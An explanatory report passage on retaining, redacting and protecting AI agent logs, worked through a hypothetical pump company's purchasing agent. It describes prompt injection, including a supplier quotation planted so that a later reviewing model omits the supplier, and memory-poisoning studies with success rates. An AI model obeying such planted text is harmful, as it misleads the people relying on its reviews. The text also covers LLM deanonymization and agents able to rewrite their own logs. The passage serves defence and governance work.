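AI logs also carry a danger that older kinds of log mostly don't, called prompt injection. A model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it can't always tell them apart, so it may follow an instruction that someone has hidden in a document it reads.

If the text is stored, it can affect a different model later. Suppose a supplier sends the pump company a quotation that tells AI systems to treat the supplier as already vetted. The purchasing agent ignores this instruction, but its software saves the whole quotation in the log. A month later, Marta asks another model to read the month's trajectories and list suppliers that nobody vetted. That model follows the instruction and leaves the supplier off the list.

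Text planted in an agent's memory can do repeated damage because the agent may retrieve it for every similar task. In *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents* (2025), Dong and colleagues tested agents that shared one memory among all their users. The attacker could only chat with the agent like any other user, but the planted notes entered the memory in over 95% of attempts, and the agent later gave a different user the wrong result in around 70%.

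Those conditions favoured the attacker. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) repeated the attack on agents whose memory already contained genuine entries, and found it much less effective. An agent at the pump company would be closer to the first case when newly installed and to the second after a year of work. Neither study tested a model reviewing another agent's logs, so Marta's risk could be higher or lower than these figures.

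Attackers are already trying prompt injection outside the laboratory. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attacks on several tools for building agents. The attackers sent prompts meant to make an agent run a command, though they couldn't see its response directly. These attacks didn't go through stored logs.

Codewall's agent could directly edit 95 system prompts, or standing instructions, for McKinsey's Lilli. An intruder with that access could have changed the advice that thousands of consultants received, and they would have had little reason to suspect it.

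### Identifying people after their names are gone

Notion described most of the stolen transcripts as "unattributable", meaning they had no author or workspace label. They also contained no tool results. These omissions make the transcripts less dangerous, but the author may still be recognisable from what they wrote.

The details in a stolen chat can show who wrote it, even with no name attached. Suppose the pump company has 400 employees and the chat shows that the writer buys things for the company, which only 12 of them do. Three of those 12 order castings, and only Dana was in hospital on the Wednesday mentioned in the chat.

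AI has made this sort of detective work much easier. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI, after removing identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, gave 24 of the interviews with scientists to a widely available model that could search the web. The model linked six of the interviews to specific publications. When a publication had several authors, the link narrowed the search but did not always identify the person interviewed.

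In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) used language models to match accounts without real names to the people behind them. In their best result, the method found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none at that level of accuracy.

At those rates, a search for 1,000 people would produce about 680 correct matches and 76 wrong ones. If a company used this method to find out who wrote a leaked complaint, it could punish someone who had never seen the complaint because of a wrong match.

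The results don't transfer directly to work logs, because a forum account may contain years of posts, while a stolen transcript may be a page long. But an employer looking for the author only has to choose among its own staff. Sidhu and colleagues also warn that people could be identified from the logs that companies keep for investigating incidents, even when the companies replace names with pseudonyms. The same concern applies to the 20 million ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI had to de-identify for the copyright case.

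### Misuse by the people who hold the logs

Dragos tested marketplaces that send each AI request to the cheapest seller, who passes it on. These sellers could switch on logging and read their customers' prompts without breaking in, according to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the incidents. The bait prompts mentioned test servers, and some people tried to log in to them. Those the researchers traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections.

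A company can have more respectable reasons for using logged data. Dragos found that a Chinese AI laboratory's systems had picked up web links from over half the prompts it received from the team, including about two thirds of the prompts marked for no data collection or zero retention. MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, explained on 24 November that its security monitoring had saved links from some requests that came through other companies and automatically visited some of them. It switched this off for the routes it had identified and deleted the links. It found no disclosure of prompts or responses to anyone else, apart from the visits.

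Checking links for malicious sites is a normal security measure, but it can expose private documents. Many companies share such documents through links that work for anyone who has them. If Dana had pasted one into her prompt, MiniMax's software could have opened the document.

Employees who read logs out of curiosity or spite are harder to detect, because they may have a legitimate login. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Ring, Amazon's home camera company, of giving staff and contractors access to customers' private videos. One employee had watched thousands of recordings of women in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms, and stopped only after a colleague noticed.

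An administrator with access to AI logs could look up what a colleague has asked about her health or pay. At Meta, people across the company could access staff-tracking data before an engineer noticed, though this doesn't show that anyone misused it.

### Which harms depend on keeping logs

Some of these harms would disappear if nobody stored the conversations. Others would not.

| Harm | Does it need a stored log? |
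|---|---|
| Theft from an open database or a flawed assistant | Yes |
| Theft of a supplier's old prompts, as at Fireworks and Together | Yes |
| Shared chats in search results | Yes, and the user also has to publish the chat |
| Planted text that affects a later task | Yes, in a log or in memory |
| Planted text that affects the current task | No |
| An intruder watching requests on a server | No |
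| A dishonest reseller reading prompts | No, because every prompt passes through its systems |
| Browser extensions and trackers copying chats | No |

Where an intruder can read both old logs and new requests, the amount exposed is roughly:

days of conversation exposed = days the company keeps logs + days the intruder stays

Suppose the pump company's vendor keeps logs for 30 days. An intruder who stays for one day gets 31 days of conversation, compared with one day if the vendor stored nothing. An intruder who stays for 120 days gets 150 days instead of 120, so storage adds only a quarter. Keeping logs for a short time therefore helps most against a quick theft, such as someone copying an open database, and much less against an intruder who goes unnoticed for months, like those Dragos caught at the hosts.

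Storing no logs also makes it harder to work out what a thief took. Notion could show affected customers their stolen chats because Fireworks could identify the data the thieves had reached. If an intruder had copied the same chats while they passed through a server that kept no logs, Notion's customers might not have known which passwords to change.

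## How long to keep logs and in what form

A log can help an investigator only if it still exists when somebody notices a problem. Keeping logs longer makes that more likely, but it also leaves more for a thief to copy. A company can estimate both effects before it decides how long to keep its logs.

### A worked estimate

Suppose the problems that the pump company's agent causes come to light after 60 days on average. Some surface the next morning and others take months. The simplest model of such delays is the exponential distribution, which assumes that a problem nobody has noticed yet has the same chance of surfacing every day. If the company keeps each log for *T* days, the share of problems that surface while the log still exists is:

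share covered = 1 − e^(−*T* ÷ average delay)

With 30 days of logs, this is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. With 180 days, it is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%, but the company stores six times as much. The last column shows what happens if problems take three times as long to notice.

| Retention period | Stored volume | Covered if the average delay is 60 days | Covered if it is 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1 | 39% | 15% |
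| 90 days | 3 | 78% | 39% |
| 180 days | 6 | 95% | 63% |
| 540 days | 18 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

The first days of retention are the most useful. If problems are discovered an average of 60 days after they occur, extending retention from 30 to 31 days covers another 1% of them, while extending it from 180 to 181 days adds the same volume of logs but covers less than another 0.1%.

The company can use this to set a retention period by estimating the benefit and cost of keeping logs longer in euros. Suppose the agent causes five problems a year, a surviving log saves €3,000 on each, and holding one more day's worth of logs costs €15 a year in storage and risk of theft. The yearly benefit of one more day of retention is then €250 × e^(−*T* ÷ 60), which falls to the €15 cost at 169 days. If the average delay is 180 days rather than 60, the retention period becomes 309 days.

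Slower problems don't always justify keeping logs longer. If the logs were so sensitive that each extra day of retention cost €100 a year, the best period would be 55 days for the faster problems and zero for the slower ones, because a day of storage would catch too few of the slower problems to cover its cost.

These numbers are invented, but some real delays are known. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. The median time before anyone noticed an intruder was 14 days. For espionage it was 122 days, close to the median of 125 implied by the last column of the table. Attackers using BRICKSTORM, a program that hides in network equipment, went unnoticed for nearly 400 days, so companies with 90 days of logs couldn't tell how the attackers had got in.

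Kutscher therefore recommends keeping logs for well over 90 days. That advice is about break-ins rather than bad purchases, and mainly concerns administrative and network logs, which contain much less private text than an agent's trajectory. The pump company would do better to list its own past disputes, with the dates when each mistake was made and noticed. The list will understate the delays because it can't include problems that nobody has noticed yet.

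### Keeping the actions without the conversation

A company could keep a brief record of the agent's actions for a year or more and delete the conversation text much sooner. The calculation doesn't cover this option because it treats a log as a single unit.

Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, tried this on 45 real coding-agent sessions from one developer's computer. Their software recorded which tool the agent called, when, and whether the call succeeded, but left out prompts, commands and file contents. The resulting logs were a fifth of the size of the original transcripts and included a hash chain, which a laptop could check in about a third of a second.

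The original transcripts contained strings that looked like passwords or keys in 16 of the 45 sessions. Only 44 of the 1,326 affected entries were prompts typed by a person. Nearly all the rest were the agent's own messages and tool arguments, because the agent repeated secrets as it worked. The slim record contained no such strings but could still support useful checks, such as finding edits the agent had requested that never took effect.

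A record like this would not be enough in Dana's case, however, because it would show that the agent opened the inbox and then booked an order, but not that Brightline's message was an automatic receipt. A purchasing agent's action record also needs a few business facts, such as the old price, the new price and the supplier.

### Removing secrets and names before storage

If the company keeps text, it can remove passwords and personal details first. The simplest tools search for patterns, such as the shape of an email address. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 100 invented CVs. It caught 88.9% of the personal details but missed every referee's name, because an unfamiliar name has no fixed pattern. Three designs that added a language-processing model caught all the personal details. They took between 13 and 38 milliseconds, a negligible delay compared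 with the nine seconds a typical request to an AI model took in the researchers' data.

So speed isn't a good reason to skip redaction. But the CVs were short, had the same layout and drew on only five referees' names, so the perfect scores are weak evidence of how well redaction works on messy documents. *RedactionBench* (2026) is a harder test, with 200 documents. The best systems averaged 0.71 on a measure modelled on two others that run from 0 to 1. That score can't be compared directly with the 88.9% because it isn't a catch rate, but it shows that redaction is far from solved.

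Redacting a log can also destroy evidence without hiding the person's identity. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built data-processing tasks for invented customers and introduced faults, such as returning the wrong customer's records. A diagnostic program then tried to repair each fault using the log.

| Version of the log | Correct results in 210 faulty runs | Runs in which a text search singled out the customer, of 240 |
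|---|---|---|
| Pattern-based redaction | 140 | 225 |
| Consistent pseudonyms | 210 | 0 |
| A note saying whether the records belonged to the right customer | 210 | 0 |

Pattern-based redaction replaced both customers' identifiers with blanks, so the program couldn't detect that they differed. It also left the right customer's details in other places, such as an encoded email address. Consistent pseudonyms showed that the two customers were different without naming either. Xu and colleagues also tried a second, independently written program, which succeeded in all 42 faulty runs with pseudonyms but only 39 with the notes.

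Even with pseudonyms, an attacker who knew how many records each customer had could identify the right customer in 97 of the 240 runs, whichever of 15 versions of the log they saw. Removing certain counts from the version with notes prevented this without affecting the original program's repairs. At the pump company, calling Brightline "Supplier 7" throughout a trajectory would let Marta check that the reply came from the supplier whose price had changed. But someone in the trade might still recognise an order for 4,000 castings at €37.90.

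Some investigations lose little from redaction. In *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026), replacing names, emails and phone numbers barely affected a method that identifies which agent wrote a text from patterns in its wording. A company should therefore test whether it can still answer the questions it expects to ask using redacted logs.

### Deleting on a schedule

Another option is to keep the full log briefly and then replace it with a summary. But a summary can omit an important step or preserve a secret the company meant to delete. Using software to copy fixed fields from the log is safer than using a model to select what was important, though the software can't capture details that nobody created a field for.

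The full log also has to last as long as the task. OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, automatically deletes its runtime logs after 24 hours, according to *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026). Its session transcripts, which are stored separately, are the richest evidence, but investigators can reconstruct events in the most detail by using both. In Khan and Kumar K S's data, 19 of the 45 sessions lasted more than a day, and the longest lasted about 43 days. A company should start the retention period when a task ends, or the beginning of the log could be deleted before the agent has finished.

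Deleting a log is difficult when backups contain more copies. One solution is to encrypt each task's log with its own key and destroy the key when the retention period ends. This makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in backups. A hash chain calculated from the encrypted text would still work, so an auditor could confirm that nobody had removed an entry.

Destroying the key doesn't erase text that someone has already decrypted and exported, or memories the agent derived from it. The company also has to delete every backup of the key. If it uses one key for a whole month of logs, it can't keep the logs of a disputed order without keeping everything else from that month. If it destroys a key by mistake during a lawsuit, it has destroyed evidence.

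### Deciding who holds the keys

The pump company could keep the logs, or at least the encryption keys, away from its AI provider. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that by 23 November 2026, Anthropic's enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Anthropic says customers can separately choose to use their own storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review.

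Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that, in return, the customer's security team has to staff the queue of warnings. A large bank already has people for this, but a pump manufacturer with 400 employees may not. A warning that goes only to the customer is also of little use if the customer is misusing the model. And if the manufacturer has the only full copy of the log, Brightline has to trust the manufacturer not to lose the key.

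No one person inside the company needs to be able to open a conversation alone, because the software can split the key into two parts that are useless separately. In a simplified version with one-digit keys, suppose the key is 7. The software picks a random digit for Marta, say 4, and gives the data-protection officer 3, because 4 + 3 = 7. (If a sum goes above 9, they keep only the last digit.) Marta can't work out the key from her 4, because the officer could have any digit from 0 to 9.

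Splitting the key between two people prevents casual snooping, unless they collude or one administrator can reset both their accounts. It can also slow an urgent investigation when one of them is on holiday, so the company needs a deputy for each.

Permission to write to the log matters as much as permission to read it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep their logs in a simple file that a malicious tool can overwrite. It recommends storage that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes a log that the agent can rewrite as only "self-report, however detailed it is".

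### Extending the period when something goes wrong

A company can also set its software to stop deleting a task's log when someone reports an incident or issues a legal hold. In Dana's case, the pump company withheld payment on 29 September, three days before the vendor deleted the log. If withholding payment on a disputed invoice had automatically stopped the deletion of related logs, the trajectory would have been preserved.

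This protects evidence during a long dispute, but only if someone notices the problem before the log is deleted. If problems take an average of 60 days to notice and the company keeps logs for 30 days, it would still lose the log in 61% of cases.

It can improve on this by extending the period for risky tasks before anyone complains. Suppose a simple rule flags any task in which the agent changes a price. It flags 5% of tasks, and these cause 60% of the later problems. The company keeps flagged logs for 180 days and the rest for 30:

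- share covered = 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 39% = 73%
- average retention = 0.05 × 180 + 0.95 × 30 = 37.5 days

Coverage rises from 39% to 73%, while the stored volume grows by only a quarter if flagged tasks are no longer than others. To reach 73% by keeping all logs for the same period, the company would have to keep them for 78 days, which would take 2.6 times the original volume. The benefit depends on how well the rule picks out the tasks that cause problems. If flagged tasks caused only 5% of the problems, coverage would be 42%.

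Companies also have to be able to extend retention in practice. *Ephemerality and Managing Records in the Age of AI* (Ramsden and Loring, 2026) advises them to decide in advance who can suspend deletion, to secure the right to preserve and export a vendor's logs, and to test whether they can hold relevant material without keeping every interaction.

### Keep little

Keeping less log data limits what a company can leak, misuse or hand over. It also protects people who never agreed to the risk, such as a colleague whose illness someone mentions in a prompt. The lawyers Ramsden and Loring accept that a sensible retention programme may rightly keep nothing. In their view, a company fails when it can't explain whether it chose not to keep a record, deleted it on schedule or lost it when it should have preserved it.

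A company may need its logs to defend itself, and prosecutors can now ask whether a decision to keep nothing was reasonable. A duty to keep particular records still applies when the technology changes. In January 2025, 12 financial firms agreed to pay US regulators a total of $63.1 million because they had failed to preserve messages that staff sent on some channels. Those cases didn't involve AI, but a firm could be penalized in the same way if its staff used a chatbot that deletes everything.

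This position makes most sense for open-ended chats, which contain a lot of private material and in which the software takes no action. It is much weaker for an agent that spends the company's money.

### Keep nearly everything

Nobody knows in advance which detail in a log will matter. Whoever designed the pump company's log probably didn't expect a dispute to depend on the wording of an automatic receipt. Even Pustozerova and colleagues, who want the full context stored, say the trade-off between storing it and limiting privacy risks and storage costs still needs study.

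Stored logs also help providers catch misuse that is spread over many requests, a point that even OpenAI accepts while defending zero data retention.

A log doesn't stop anything by itself, which is the weakness of this position. Shi and DiFranzo argue that recording an agent's actions can become a substitute for accountability, because it leaves users to find errors after it is too late to prevent them. Of the 63 papers and documents they examined, only six clearly showed the points where someone could stop the agent, and only two showed how to recover from a mistake. A required approval would have stopped order 8841, but keeping the full trajectory for ten years would not have.

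Keeping everything also means storing a worker's question about sick pay for as long as a purchasing agent's price change, even though the question could do more harm if it leaked and would rarely help an investigation.

### Keep full logs briefly and extend them on cause

Ezell and colleagues take a middle position. They want developers and deployers to store complete logs for an initial period, extend that period if an investigation requires it, and keep logs longer for risky uses such as purchasing.

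Their proposal to restrict who qualifies for zero data retention fits this position. An honest customer with strong privacy needs could still get it, while someone planning misuse would find it harder to avoid leaving evidence. By default, Anthropic instead restricts it by model, applying the 30-day rule to its strongest models.

However, approving only trustworthy customers does little about honest mistakes, and it could favour large companies that can handle the paperwork. A small law firm may need confidentiality as much as a bank does. For agents, a better condition would be that the customer keeps its own trajectories. The model provider could then store nothing, and the customer could still investigate.

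The main objection to this position is that a reason to keep a log longer may appear after the log has been deleted. That is a fair criticism of a short period chosen out of habit, such as 30 days. A company can answer most of it by measuring its delays and keeping logs of risky tasks longer, so this is the best of the three positions for agents that act on a company's systems.

### A schedule for the purchasing agent

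The pump company could adopt the schedule below, with each period starting when the task ends. The schedule assumes that ordinary problems surface after 60 days on average and slow ones after 180. No AI-specific law sets a minimum retention period for this agent's logs, and the company would keep invoices and contracts under its usual rules.

| What the company stores | How long | Reason |
|---|---|---|
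| Action record: tool, time, login, approval, supplier, old and new price, order number | 18 months | Covers about 95% of slow problems and contains little private text |
| Full trajectory of an ordinary task, with its own encryption key | 90 days | Covers 78% of ordinary problems and allows time for an invoice to arrive |
| Full trajectory if the agent changed a price or ordered more than €100,000 of goods | 180 days | Covers 95% of ordinary problems in the tasks where mistakes cost most |
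| Reasoning text | Same as the trajectory | Helps investigators form theories but is weak evidence alone |
| Contract text the agent read | Same as the trajectory; afterwards only its hash and version number | The contract system has the original, and the hash can show which text the agent saw |
| Each memory note, its source and any changes | 18 months after the note's last use | A wrong or planted note can cause trouble long after the agent saves it |
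| Passwords and keys | Never; software replaces them with a label | An investigator needs to know that the agent used a key, not what the key was |
| Health details and other private remarks | Never; staff delete any that the filter misses | The company doesn't need them to buy castings |
| Timings and token counts | 30 days | Engineers use them to find technical faults, which usually show up quickly |
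| The model provider's copy | None if available, otherwise the provider's shortest period | The company has its own trajectory, so a second copy mostly adds risk |
| List of who opened a log and why | 18 months | Staff can check whether someone read their conversations |
| Anything connected to a dispute or incident | Until the matter ends, with a review every 90 days | A legal hold overrides deletion, and the review stops the company from keeping logs it no longer needs |

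Order 8841 meets both conditions for the longer period, so its trajectory would have lasted until 1 March 2027 even if nobody had complained. Brightline's call on 29 September would have frozen it well before then. If the note about not waiting for Dana caused another bad order in April, Marta could trace the note to the night the agent saved it, and she would find nothing about the hospital.
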